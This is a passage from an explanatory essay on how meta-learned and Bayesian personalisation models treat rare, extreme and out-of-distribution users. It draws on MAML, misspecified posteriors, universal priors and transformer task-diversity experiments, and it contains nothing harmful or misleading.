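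With the bell curve alone, every further standard deviation requires 16 more signals. With either of the alternatives, the number of signals needed soon stops rising. Extreme users therefore need many more signals because of the shape of the prior as well as their distance from the mean. A statistician can choose that shape, but a meta-trained model learns it from its training population. A later section covers what happens when that population has heavy tails.

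### How a shared starting point favours the majority

Even a model that updates perfectly needs this extra evidence for rare and extreme users. Some meta-training methods are less flexible and may serve a minority worse than Bayes' rule would. One of the most widely used is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. It searches for a single set of starting parameters from which a model can adapt to any user in a few small steps.

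Training with MAML has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the algorithm copies the shared starting parameters and adjusts the copy to one user's data with a few steps of gradient descent, each of which moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In the outer loop, it tests the adjusted copy on other data from the same user, then changes the shared starting parameters to reduce the loss after adjustment, averaged over many users. Good starting parameters may therefore predict poorly until the inner steps adjust them.

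Yu, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Adaptive Meta Learning for Cold-start User Preference Prediction*, use a very simple case to show why this favours the majority. Two groups make up shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the users and want the values *x*₁ and *x*₂. The model has one parameter, θ, and its loss for a user who wants *x* is (θ − *x*)². One inner step of size α changes the gap between the parameter and the user's preference as follows:

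gap after the step = (1 − 2α) × (θ − *x*)

The step reduces both groups' gaps by the same factor, so the factor doesn't affect which starting point is best. The best starting point minimises the average squared distance to the users, so it is the weighted mean *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂. With a 90 to 10 split, this mean is one tenth of the way from the majority's value to the minority's. The minority therefore starts nine times as far from its value as the majority does from its own, and its squared error after the step is 81 times as large.

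If the majority is at *b* = 0 and the minority at *b* = 3, the best starting point is 0.3. With a step size of 0.25, one step halves the distance between the starting point and each group's *b*. The model then puts majority users at 0.15 and minority users at 1.65.

A few small steps from a shared starting point have the same effect as shrinkage, with 1 − 2α in place of 4 / (*n* + 4), but for a different reason. In the lemma, the model receives each user's preference without noise and falls short only because the step is small. A step size of one half would give exactly the right value for both groups. Developers prefer small steps because real evidence is noisy, and a large step would fit the noise. A single starting point has to lie between the two groups, whereas a Bayesian predictor whose prior included the two groups would need only enough evidence to tell them apart before it reached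 the right value.

Differences between real groups are much smaller than the lemma might suggest. Yu and colleagues tested an existing MAML-based recommender on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They classed users as "major" if at least three of their age, gender, occupation and postcode were among the most common values, and as "minor" otherwise. The recommender's mean squared error was 1.413 for major users and 1.506 for minor users, who made up 35 percent of the total. This difference of about 7 percent was not statistically significant at the usual level (*p* = 0.071). Under the lemma, the ratio for a 65 to 35 split would be 3.4. But the lemma applies to groups in which everyone wants the same thing, whereas people of the same age and occupation like different films, and noise in the ratings adds error for both groups. Because the test grouped people by demographic profile,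 it may also have missed users with common profiles and unusual tastes.

The remedy is to give each user a different step size. In the lemma, a larger step for the minority lowers both the minority's error and the total error. In practice, a small network takes the user's profile as input and sets the step size, so the model can adapt more for users who are far from the starting point.

On MovieLens, adaptive step sizes alone slightly increased the errors, to 1.471 for major users and 1.569 for minor ones. Adding a penalty to the training loss reduced them to 1.194 and 1.236. The penalty is large when a user has both a steep gradient at the starting point and a large step size, so it steers training towards a starting point that already suits each user fairly well. With a very weak penalty, the errors went back up to 1.464 and 1.601. The main benefit therefore seems to come from a better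 starting point, even though the lemma was an argument for adaptive steps. A third version, which borrowed step sizes from similar users, improved the results for both groups but left the difference between them about as large as before.

### Giving unusual users more weight in training

Developers can also make unusual users count for more during training. For an ideal predictor, we can calculate exactly what this would cost everyone else. Compare the predictor with one that knew the user's kind from the beginning. By Bayes' rule, its total extra loss over the user's whole history is

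extra loss = log₂(posterior / prior)

where both probabilities are for the user's true kind. Once the model is nearly certain of the kind, the posterior is close to 1 and the extra loss is close to log₂(1 / prior). This is 6.6 bits for a kind that makes up 1 percent of training and 3.3 bits for one that makes up 10 percent.

If developers sampled a 1 percent minority so often that it made up 10 percent of the training data, the total loss over a user's entire history would eventually fall by 3.3 bits for each minority user and rise by about 0.14 bits for each majority user. The average loss would still rise, because there are 99 majority users for every minority user, so ordinary training doesn't oversample the minority. But developers who care about the worst-served users could do so with very little harm to anyone else.

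Experiments have found smaller benefits than this calculation might suggest. Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling, which gives extra weight to the users it predicts worst, on PRISM, a collection of real people's choices between chatbot answers. They used 1,287 users with about six conversations each and kept half of the users out of training. For these new users, the method predicted 64.9 percent of choices correctly, compared with 64.2 percent for a reward model that treats everyone alike. For the worst-served tenth of the new users, accuracy was 37.9 percent with the full method, 37.2 percent without the extra weighting, and 36.1 percent without meta-learning. Both parts of the method seem to help these users a little, but the model still predicted their choices less accurately than a coin toss would.

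That last figure probably exaggerates how poorly the model predicts these users' choices. The researchers identified the worst-served users by their test results, and each user had few test conversations. If a model were right 65 percent of the time for every user and each user had ten test choices, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37 percent by chance. Some users in this group may be no more unusual than anyone else.

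More weight did not always help, either. Cai and colleagues normally treated the half of users with the highest losses as hard to learn. When they narrowed that group to the top tenth, overall accuracy fell and the worst-served users did no better. A user can have a high loss because their tastes are unusual or because their choices are inconsistent, and giving inconsistent choices extra weight mostly makes a model fit noise.

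*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) weights groups instead of individuals. It trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps shifting weight toward the groups with the highest loss. It also prepares the model for altered prompts and unreliable preference labels. Jian and Yang tested the method on a small Qwen model, using data with a different mix of groups than in training. Standard preference training reached 76.2 percent accuracy on the worst-served group, and shifting the weights alone raised this only to 76.8. The full method reached 81.7, and the version that only prepared for altered prompts reached 80.4. The groups were clusters of similar texts, not of people, so this is only indirect evidence about users. Still, it suggests that a model may do badly on a group for reasons that extra weight does not address.

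One such reason is a shortage of data. Jian and Yang prove, under simplifying assumptions, an upper bound on how far their trained model can be from the best possible one. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples in the smallest group, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many examples. Extra weight makes the existing examples count for more but doesn't add new ones.

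The most encouraging results come from LinkedIn. Wang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) report in *LiMAML* that frequent visitors are usually over-represented in the company's training data, and that improvements to its models had seldom helped people with little data. Their system treats each member as a task and uses MAML to adapt a small part of a larger network. It then stores that part's output as a short list of numbers describing the member, which takes much less space than storing a separate network for each of more than a billion members.

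In week-long live tests, the system raised the click rate on in-app notifications by 2.0 percent overall, by 7.7 percent among infrequent users who had visited in at least one of the past four weeks, and by 4.9 percent among people who had been away for at least 28 days but had visited within three months. The click rate on phone notifications rose by 0.6 percent overall, by 3.7 percent among the infrequent users, and by 11.2 percent among those who had been away. Members who had joined in the past four weeks, and whose data were not in the training set, clicked on 5.3 percent more of the phone notifications, but the in-app system made no clear difference for them.

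In an offline test on phone notifications, meta-learning added the most for members with little data. Wang and colleagues compared LinkedIn's meta-learning system with an ordinary network, fine-tuning both on each member's recent data. They measured how well each ranked notifications the member tapped above those the member ignored. For members with more than 25 examples, the two systems improved on the unadapted network by 1.64 and 1.63 percent. For members with fewer than 25, the meta-learning system gained 1.38 percent and ordinary fine-tuning gained 1.09 percent.

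These members visited infrequently, but they did not necessarily have unusual tastes. Someone who rarely opens LinkedIn may want the same notifications as everyone else, and a starting point learned from the whole population would then suit them well. That starting point could be a poor guide for a member whose tastes are far from average, and a short history would give the model little evidence for correcting it. The LinkedIn results do not separate these two kinds of member.

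## What happens to users whose values no training user held

Rare and extreme users can overcome a low prior by supplying more evidence, but more evidence doesn't help a user whose kind has a prior weight of zero. As Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes, odds of 0 to 1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still 0 to 1.

Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, describes someone who is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones comes from a fair coin, and so gives every biased coin a prior weight of zero. After 100 zeros in a row, this person still gives the next item a 50 percent chance of being a one. The evidence changes nothing because the prior contains only one possibility. A model of users has many possibilities, and its posterior weights must add up to one, so the choices of a user whose values no training user held shift weight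 among the kinds of user the model already includes.

### The closest available type

Of the two types of user from the previous section, one picks option A one time in three and the other picks it two times in three. The model starts with even odds between them. Suppose a new user picks A 95 percent of the time. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the two-thirds type, and each B halves them. In 20 choices this user will typically pick A 19 times and B once, which brings the odds to 2^18, or about 262,000 to 1. The model now gives the two-thirds type almost all of the probability, so it predicts that the user will pick A 67 percent of the time, which is 28 points too low. More choices won't help, because the prediction is a weighted average of one third and two thirds and can never be higher than two thirds.

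The model eventually assigns everyone who picks A more than half the time to this type. The table shows roughly how many choices it takes for the odds to reach 1,000 to 1, and the long-run error in the model's prediction.

| How often the user picks A | Choices until the odds are 1,000 to 1 | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11 | 28 points too low |
| 80% | 17 | 13 points too low |
| 67% | 30 | none |
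| 60% | 50 | 7 points too high |
| 51% | 500 | 16 points too high |

The user who chooses A 95 percent of the time makes the model certain almost three times as fast as a user who belongs to the type. Each A is evidence for the type that chooses A two thirds of the time over the type that chooses it one third of the time, and the 95 percent user chooses A more often. For the user at 60 percent, the model could match the true rate exactly by keeping 80 percent of its weight on the first type and 20 percent on the second. The posterior goes on to put more than 80 percent on the first type, because Bayes' rule compares the types as rival explanations of the choices instead of blending them to get a better fit.

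Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model eventually stays within a limited set of possibilities. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a general version in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that also covers how quickly this happens. The posterior concentrates on the possibilities in the prior's support with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Here, that means the user type whose predictions incur the fewest extra bits of loss on the user's choices.

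An example with two types shows why. Each choice changes the log odds between the types by the log of the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. On average, this change equals the difference between the types' divergences from the user. For the user at 95 percent, the divergence is 0.35 bits per choice for the two-thirds type and 1.25 bits for the one-third type. The log odds therefore shift toward the two-thirds type by an average of 0.90 bits per choice, which doubles the odds 18 times in 20 choices.

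The 0.35 bits is also the model's continuing extra loss on each choice this user makes. A rare user's total extra loss is capped, at 6.6 bits for a kind that makes up 1 percent of training. The absent user's total passes 6.6 bits within 20 choices and keeps growing.

The theorem assumes that the user's choices are independent and all follow the same probabilities. Apart from a technical condition on likelihood ratios, it has three more requirements:

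- At least one available type gives a positive probability to everything the user might do.
- The prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the closest type, however small the neighbourhood.
- The available types are not too varied, so that a limited number of statistical tests can tell the closest type from all those at any given distance from it.

If these requirements hold, the posterior weight on types further than any chosen distance from the closest type shrinks to zero. The two-type example meets all of them. It would fail the first if both types always picked A, because a single B would then have probability zero under each type and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the second requirement alone is not enough. They also begin to extend the results to observations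 that are independent but follow different probabilities, which is closer to the situation of real users, who face a different pair of answers each time.

The closest type in this sense may not be the one whose choice rate is nearest the user's. Suppose the user picks A 95 percent of the time, and the available types pick it 70 percent and 99.99 percent of the time. The posterior settles on the 70 percent type, even though the other type is only about 5 points from the user. The user picks B one time in twenty, and each B is extremely improbable for a type that picks it one time in 10,000. The divergence is 0.29 bits for the 70 percent type and 0.38 bits for the 99.99 percent type.

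Long odds in favour of one user type show only that the other types fit worse. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* illustrates this with a test between two hypotheses about a success rate. One gives the rate a fixed value, and the other says that it is lower, with all lower values equally likely. After *n* successes in a row, the odds favour the fixed value by *n* + 1 to 1, whatever that value is. If the fixed value is 1 percent and a user picks A 20 times in a row, the model will favour 1 percent by 21 to 1, even though the probability of 20 As in a row at that rate is only 10^−40.

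### A user halfway between two types

A user who picks A exactly half the time is equally far from the one-third and two-thirds types. Starting from even odds on the two types, the model first predicts 50 percent for this user, which is correct, and evidence then makes the prediction worse. The log odds depend on the user's lead in As over Bs, which goes up or down by one with equal probability at every choice. The typical size of this lead grows in proportion to the square root of the number of choices. After 100 choices, there is a 76 percent chance that the model assigns more than 90 percent probability to one type or the other. After 10,000 choices, the chance is 98 percent.

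Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, analyzes the same problem using a fair coin and two hypotheses that put the probability of heads at 45 and 55 percent. With enough tosses, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on one hypothesis, and chance determines which. For any one user, this doesn't last, because the lead always returns to zero eventually. The posterior therefore swings back and forth between the two types, at intervals that tend to get longer. Berk had already shown by example that a misspecified posterior need not converge to anything.

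Including every possible rate in the prior doesn't fully solve the problem. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2018) considers a prior that covers all coins, with half its weight spread evenly over those that favour heads and half over those that favour tails. With a fair coin, the estimated rate settles on 50 percent, but the posterior probability that the coin favours heads never settles on one half. In the long run, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A model with this prior would learn that our user picks A half the time, yet for one such user in five it would assign more than 90 percent probability to a lean that the user doesn't have.

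The user who is blunt about code and gentle about health can easily produce an exact tie, which Kleijn and van der Vaart call "somewhat artificial". Suppose the model knows only the two types from the running example, one that picks the blunter answer 80 percent of the time on every subject and one that picks it 20 percent of the time. If half of this user's choices concern code and half concern health, they pick the blunter answer half the time overall, and the posterior never settles on either type. If 15 of their first 20 choices concern code, they will typically pick 13 blunter answers and 7 gentler ones. Each blunter choice multiplies the odds of the blunt type by 4 and each gentler choice divides them by 4, so the odds go from 9 to 1 against the blunt type to 455 to 1 in favour. The model is then right about code, but it predicts that the user will pick the blunter answer about health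 80 percent of the time, when the true rate is 20 percent.

### Which users are outside the support

Bayes' rule compares types only by the probabilities they give to the evidence. For predicting choices, a type is therefore a pattern of behaviour, and two people with different values who would always choose alike belong to the same type. A user is absent if no types in the prior match their behaviour exactly or arbitrarily closely. Close matches must count for traits that vary by degree, because a bell curve gives weight to every interval around a value of *b* but none to the exact value.

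A user can hold a value that no training user held and still be within the support of the training distribution. For example, every training user might like to get a recommendation, while a new user wants only the considerations on each side. If answers without recommendations are usually shorter, the model can predict most of this user's choices by treating them as someone who likes short answers. It will go wrong when the choice is between a short answer with a recommendation and a long one without, and only those choices reveal that the training distribution doesn't include this user.

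Some values were present in the training population but left no trace in the data. For example, training users may have differed in how gently they wanted an assistant to speak about bereavement, while all of their recorded choices concerned code. The training loss is then the same whatever the model would predict about bereavement, so the data don't determine whether the model gives any weight to a user with a particular preference about it. That depends on how the network generalises. A gap in the new user's own history has a similar effect. Kleijn and van der Vaart point out that if two possibilities differ only in cases that never occur, neither the observations nor the posterior can separate them. After a thousand choices about code, two types of user who differ only about bereavement still have the same relative weights as in the prior.

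A user may also share the training users' values but weight them differently. Suppose every training user cared about accuracy and kindness and gave kindness between 20 and 60 percent of the weight, while a new user gives it 90 percent. The model's prior gives this user a small probability if it tapers off beyond 60 percent, but none if it stops there, in which case the posterior will usually settle at 60 percent.

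Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, study weightings of this kind for helpfulness and length, and call the untrained region a "preference coverage gap". They compared two ways of answering a user in the gap. One generated several answers for the user's exact weighting and kept the best. The other generated answers for nearby weightings, most of them closer to the training data, and kept the answer that scored best on the user's own. The second method won up to 69 percent of comparisons. The models received the weighting directly, so an unfamiliar priority can cause problems even when a model doesn't have to infer it. Small differences seem harmless, however. When the researchers rotated a weighting by 5 or 10 degrees, the new scores for answers still had a correlation of about 0.98 or 0.99 with the original scores.

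When a value arose makes no difference by itself. Someone may oppose a law passed after training because they care about privacy, as many training users did. The model lacks facts about the law, but its prior may well include the right type of user. A change in one person's values is harder to handle if every type in the prior keeps the same values for life. Suppose the prior has two types, gentle and blunt, and a user makes 20 choices as a gentle user would and then becomes blunt. The model needs about 23 more choices before it again assigns the two types equal probability, even though the user matched one of them perfectly at every moment, because the prior has no type that changes. If the training histories included people who changed, the model could learn to predict such changes and adapt sooner.

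### A prior that gives everyone some weight

All of these users are absent only from a particular prior, and a better one might include them. Lindley proposed that Bayesian statistics should require every possibility to have a nonzero prior probability unless logic rules it out. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. For continuous quantities, the equivalent is a prior density that is positive everywhere.

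A very small weight can be enough to satisfy the rule. Suppose we add a third type to the example, who picks A 95 percent of the time, and give it a weight of one in a million. After about 54 choices by the user at 95 percent, this type becomes as probable as the two-thirds type, and soon after that the model's predictions become accurate.

It is easy to break the rule without noticing. Lindley's observer could allow for every possible bias of the coin and would learn from 100 zeros. But if zeros and ones alternated, this observer would still predict each item with a probability of about 50 percent. Letting each item depend on the one before fixes this, but the new model cannot fully learn a repeating pattern of 011, and so on. Each model gives zero weight to something that the next one adds.

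Universal priors are the limit of this sequence. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed considering every hypothesis that a computer program can express. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents a version in which each hypothesis has weight 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. This weight is never zero, and the total prediction error has an upper bound proportional to *K*. According to *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), if an *N*-bit program generates a stream of data without randomness, Solomonoff's method makes fewer than *N* mistakes before it predicts the rest perfectly.

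Any user whose behaviour a program could imitate is within the support of such a prior, with some technical exceptions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the method doesn't fully converge for some coins, because no program can calculate their exact bias. A program can approximate the bias as closely as we like, so this hardly matters in practice.

The objection is right that a prior need not exclude anyone, but this is less help to someone using a trained model. A weight of 2^−*K* halves with each bit added to the description. If a user's tastes took 1,000 bits to describe, and each choice favoured that description over the best simple one by 0.35 bits, as in the example, the user would have to make about 2,900 choices before the full description caught up. Shorter, rougher descriptions would probably improve the predictions sooner, but few people would supply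 enough evidence for the full one.

The length of a description also depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that some languages make it simpler to describe ten zeros followed by ones than zeros throughout, so a predictor based on such a language can expect a one after ten zeros. A universal prior could likewise favour ordinary users or odd ones, depending on the language. The usual reply is that all such priors converge with enough data. But no computer can calculate them exactly, and Neth argues that computable approximations do not always converge.

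Approximation can add especially large errors for rare users. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) compares an ideal Bayesian predictor with one whose total training loss is higher by a small amount η. If a user's type has prior weight *w*, the ideal predictor's total error grows at most in proportion to log(1/*w*), while the approximate one can have an additional error proportional to η/*w*. For a weight of one in a million and an η of 0.001 bits, log₂(1/*w*) is about 20, while η/*w* is 1,000.

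Li and Teng's proof uses the fact that bad predictions after a rare history barely raise the average loss. If a history occurs once in a million training sequences, replacing the model's next 1,000 predictions with coin tosses adds at most 0.001 bits to that average. Yet a user who always produces that history gets 1,000 useless predictions. This is a worst case, and Li and Teng also prove that the additional error, averaged over users in their training proportions, is only of order η. They see the worst case as a reason to add data for important but underrepresented tasks. Raising such a task's weight *w* from one in a million to one in a thousand would reduce η/*w* from 1,000 to 1.

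It is also unclear which users a trained network gives any weight to. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs to approximate Solomonoff's method, and larger networks did better. But they had to limit the length and running time of the programs, so even this training distribution had bounded support. They also note that a network minimises the loss on a finite training set by matching the distribution of that set exactly. Such a network would give zero probability to every history it had not seen, including those of practically all new users. Networks are useful for new users because they generalise rather than reach this minimum.

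Language models normally give at least a tiny probability to every possible next word, but that isn't enough to satisfy Cromwell's rule for types of user. Neth calls a predictor open-minded if it gives some probability to every finite sequence. The model with two types is open-minded, since either type could produce any sequence of As and Bs, but it can never learn that a user picks A 95 percent of the time. To learn that, a model must give some probability to a type of user who keeps behaving that way.

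*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) proposes only as a hypothesis that transformers have something like a universal prior. Some transformers succeed on numerical tasks outside their training range, as the next section describes. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues point out that an exact Bayesian predictor with the training tasks as its prior could at best pick the closest of those tasks. They leave open what prior would explain the transformers' success.

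## When varied training lets a model learn beyond its prior

A Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the training users can never learn exactly what a user outside that group wants. Transformers trained on enough different tasks can sometimes overcome this limit, solving new tasks more accurately than a Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the training tasks. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers that learn numerical functions, because researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer for those functions and compare it with the transformer's.

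### Memorised tasks or a general method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, set up the comparison that later experiments build on. Each task was a list of eight hidden weights, *w*. Each example had eight random inputs, *x*, and one output, *y*, equal to the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. A transformer read up to 16 examples of a task and predicted each output before seeing it. We can think of the weights as how much a user cares about each of eight properties of an answer, and the output as the user's rating.

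The researchers drew *M* tasks from a bell curve and trained the transformer on those tasks only, with fresh examples each time. They then tested it on new tasks from the same bell curve and compared its predictions with those of two estimators.

One estimator memorises the *M* training tasks. It scores each by *E*ᵢ, the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far, and takes a weighted average:

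estimate of *w* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σᵢ *c*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ = exp(−*E*ᵢ / 2σ²)

The other is ridge regression, which ignores the training tasks and looks for the weights that fit the examples best, with a penalty on large weights. If the rows of the matrix *X* are the inputs and the vector *y* holds the outputs, the formula is

estimate of *w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

Both estimators are Bayesian, but they use different priors. The memorising estimator's prior is the *M* training tasks, while ridge regression's is the whole bell curve they were drawn from. With a single weight, ridge regression is the shrinkage formula from the section on rare and extreme users.

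Suppose the only training users were at *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, and a new user sends 100 signals that average 0.6, with the noise variance of 4 used earlier. The memorising estimator estimates this user's *b* as 0.92, and ridge regression estimates it as 0.58. With more signals at the same average, the first estimate would move towards 1 and the second towards 0.6.

The transformer was trained on only *M* tasks drawn from the bell curve, and copying the memorising estimator would have given it the lowest possible training loss. With up to about 64 tasks, it roughly did this, performing well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to beat the memorising estimator on new tasks, and with tens of thousands it came close to ridge regression. Memorising would still have worked poorly on new tasks at that point. If we treat each task as an arrow in eight dimensions, the closest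 of 32,768 random tasks typically differs from a new task by about a third of the new task's length.

Raventós and colleagues located the change more exactly by giving the transformer more examples of the same tasks. With 2^14 tasks (16,384) or fewer, the extra training made it rely more on memorised tasks, as one would expect. With 2^15 (32,768) or more, the extra training brought it closer to ridge regression, although copying the memorising estimator would have given a lower training loss. The transformer therefore had to depart from the Bayesian solution for its training set to succeed on new tasks.

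This qualifies the derivation in the section on why training creates a prior. That derivation identified the predictor with the lowest loss, but these networks learned a different one. They still learned something like a prior, but one much broader than the list of training tasks. A user who matches no training user can therefore fall within the prior's support. Ridge regression also shrinks its estimates toward the average, so the model would still need extra evidence to learn about an extreme user.

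### What moves the threshold

The transformer's success on new tasks does not seem to come from blurring together training tasks that were too numerous to store precisely. To test this, the researchers compared it with an estimator that replaced each memorised task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. Too little training does not seem to explain the result either. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and training it four times as long did not move the threshold.

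The threshold rose with the number of weights in a task, from roughly 2^14 tasks for 8 weights to 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32. This is much slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which is exponential in the number of weights. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Making the smaller transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorise more. A bigger model might therefore need to train on more people before it can learn about new ones who differ from them.

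The ability to handle new tasks can also be temporary. Below the threshold, the small transformers first moved towards ridge regression, then away from it as they memorised their tasks. The number of training steps before this reversal grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Above the threshold, no reversal occurred within two million steps, though one might have occurred with longer training.

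*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a simplified model of text in which each document has one hidden topic. With enough topics, the general solution appears first and remains stable for longer the more topics there are, but a specialised solution eventually replaces it. If language models behave this way, whether a model can learn about new kinds of user depends on both how many kinds it trained on and how long it trained on them.

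### Learning in a part of the space that training left out

Raventós and colleagues drew their test tasks from the same bell curve as their training tasks, which is like testing a model on new people from the population that supplied the training users. Goddard and colleagues left a region of possible tasks out of training. Each task was again a list of weights, this time ten, scaled so that every task was a point on a sphere of radius 1. They trained transformers on tasks from a cap around one pole and tested them over the whole sphere, with 50 examples per task. The angle from the pole to the edge of the cap ranged from 15 degrees to 180, which covers the entire sphere.

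With this training distribution as its prior, an exact Bayesian estimator always outputs an average of tasks in the cap. That average can lie inside the sphere but never beyond the plane through the cap's edge. With a cap of 120 degrees, the nearest task in the cap is 60 degrees from the opposite pole. Predicting with that task would give a mean squared error of 1, the same as always predicting zero.

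Transformers trained on small caps did well inside the cap and worse outside it, although those trained on caps of 45 degrees or more already did better near the opposite pole than the Bayesian estimator could. Once the cap reached about 120 degrees, the transformers had low errors over the whole sphere, including the part not covered in training. With noise added to the outputs, this change came at about 135 degrees.

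In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94 percent of the sphere's surface, and one of 135 degrees covers more than 99 percent, so the transformers learned to handle a small missing region after training on nearly everything else. The share covered probably does not determine where the change occurs, though, since the change also came near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75 percent. The angle was also the same for transformers with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

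Users mostly supply choices rather than numbers, which makes one variant that Goddard and colleagues ran particularly relevant. In it, each output was only a yes or a no, depending on whether the weighted sum was positive. The switch to general learning still happened, at about 135 degrees. It also happened when the tasks were small neural networks with 12 parameters, at 60 or 135 degrees depending on how the researchers chose the parameters.

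To see how the number of tasks and the size of the cap interact, the researchers trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each. Three kinds of result appeared:

- With too few tasks for the size of the cap, the model memorised them and failed on all new tasks, even inside the cap.
- With enough tasks from a small cap, it learned new tasks inside the cap but not outside it.
- With enough tasks from a large cap, it learned new tasks anywhere on the sphere.

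Adding more users of the same few kinds would correspond to the middle case. They mostly help the model with new users who resemble them.

Specialisation also helped when only a few examples were available. Transformers trained on small caps then predicted tasks from their cap better than ordinary least squares, which fits the weights to the examples without any prior. With the smallest cap, 15 degrees, the transformer fell behind least squares as examples accumulated. Transformers trained on large caps performed much like least squares throughout. A model with a strong prior may well be better for a typical user who has made only a few choices, even though it would be worse for an unusual user with a long history.

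If we read a task as a user's tastes, its direction shows which properties the user cares about relative to one another, and its length, or radius, shows how strongly. Transformers trained on a cap of at least 45 degrees also succeeded on tasks with a radius below 1, which would correspond to milder versions of the training users' tastes. Goddard and colleagues report this success only for smaller radii, so it is little evidence of how a model would handle users whose tastes are stronger than anyone's in training.

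### Combining what the training tasks contain

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, partly explain the success outside the training region. They analysed a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which omits a nonlinear step that a normal transformer uses to weigh its examples. Their training tasks came from several groups, each of which varied in only some directions. They proved that the trained model can learn any task in the span of the groups, meaning any weighted sum of their tasks, even one that had zero probability in training. For tasks outside the span, the error grows with the angle between the task and the span.

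Suppose some training users differ only in how blunt they want answers to be, and others differ only in how long they want them. A newcomer who wants very blunt and very short answers is unlike anyone in training but within the span of their tastes. Someone who mainly wants jokes is outside it if the training users didn't differ in how much they wanted jokes. Goddard and colleagues cite a similar failure, in which transformers could not learn tasks at right angles to all their training tasks.

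The theorem doesn't explain the threshold at 120 degrees. The tasks in even a narrow cap span all ten dimensions, yet ordinary transformers trained on narrow caps failed on tasks far from them. Linear attention is too simple to specialise in a cap, but a full transformer can do so if its training allows it. The span of the training tasks therefore seems to be an outer limit on what a model can learn, which the model reaches only if its training is varied enough.

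Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, give reasons to doubt that transformers freely combine what they have learned. They trained a transformer on an equal mix of straight lines and sine waves. Given examples from a line or a wave, it recognised which it was and predicted well. They then gave it examples from the sum of a line and a wave. The predictions were reasonable when either one made up most of the sum, because the sum was then close to a function the transformer had learned. When both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and fitted neither the examples nor either family.

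Yadlowsky and colleagues found the same pattern with unusual versions of familiar functions. In training, wave frequencies averaged 1, and frequencies above 5 or below 0.01 were extremely rare. The transformer did well on moderately unusual frequencies, but its predictions broke down at the extremes. The researchers conclude that in-context learning may depend more on the range of functions the training data cover than on any general ability to extrapolate.

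The results conflict less than they seem to. In Goddard and colleagues' experiment, adding two tasks gives another task of the same form, so one procedure for estimating weights works for all of them. A line plus a wave has a different form from either, and a model that has learned to fit lines and waves has not learned to separate a mixture of them. Two families of functions may also be too few, since Panwar and colleagues found that transformers could handle new families after training on enough of them (see the section on priors).

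The user who is blunt about code and gentle about health resembles the line plus the wave, because each half is familiar and the combination is new. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) suggests that an agent may be able to carry out a task outside the support by splitting it into subtasks inside it. A model that treated code and health as separate tasks, and used only the relevant choices for each, could identify a blunt user for code and a gentle user for health. But the errors on the subtasks add up, and somebody has to find the right way to divide the task. Dividing by subject is obvious here, but a user's tastes could depend on something harder to see, such as whether they had already asked the question elsewhere.

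### The shape of the training population

The number of training tasks and the region they cover don't determine how the tasks are spread within that region. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derive an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer when training and test tasks vary in different ways. Part of the error depends on how well the two kinds of variation match, and this part increases most when the new tasks vary in directions in which the training tasks hardly varied. A measure of mismatch taken from the formula also predicted how well an ordinary two-layer transformer would do on different collections of test tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.39 to 0.98 for three other measures.

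If the formula carries over to people, a model would learn a new user's preferences most accurately on traits that varied a lot among its training users. If those users differed greatly in how long they wanted answers to be but only slightly in how blunt, the model would readily adapt the length of its answers to a new user but treat much of the evidence about bluntness as noise.

Adding more training tasks of the same kind does not always help. In the simplified model, it reduced the error on new tasks that varied in the same directions as the training tasks. It could increase the error on new tasks that varied mainly in directions where the training tasks varied little. Presumably the extra training tasks taught the model the patterns in the training population more precisely, and those patterns were wrong for these new tasks.

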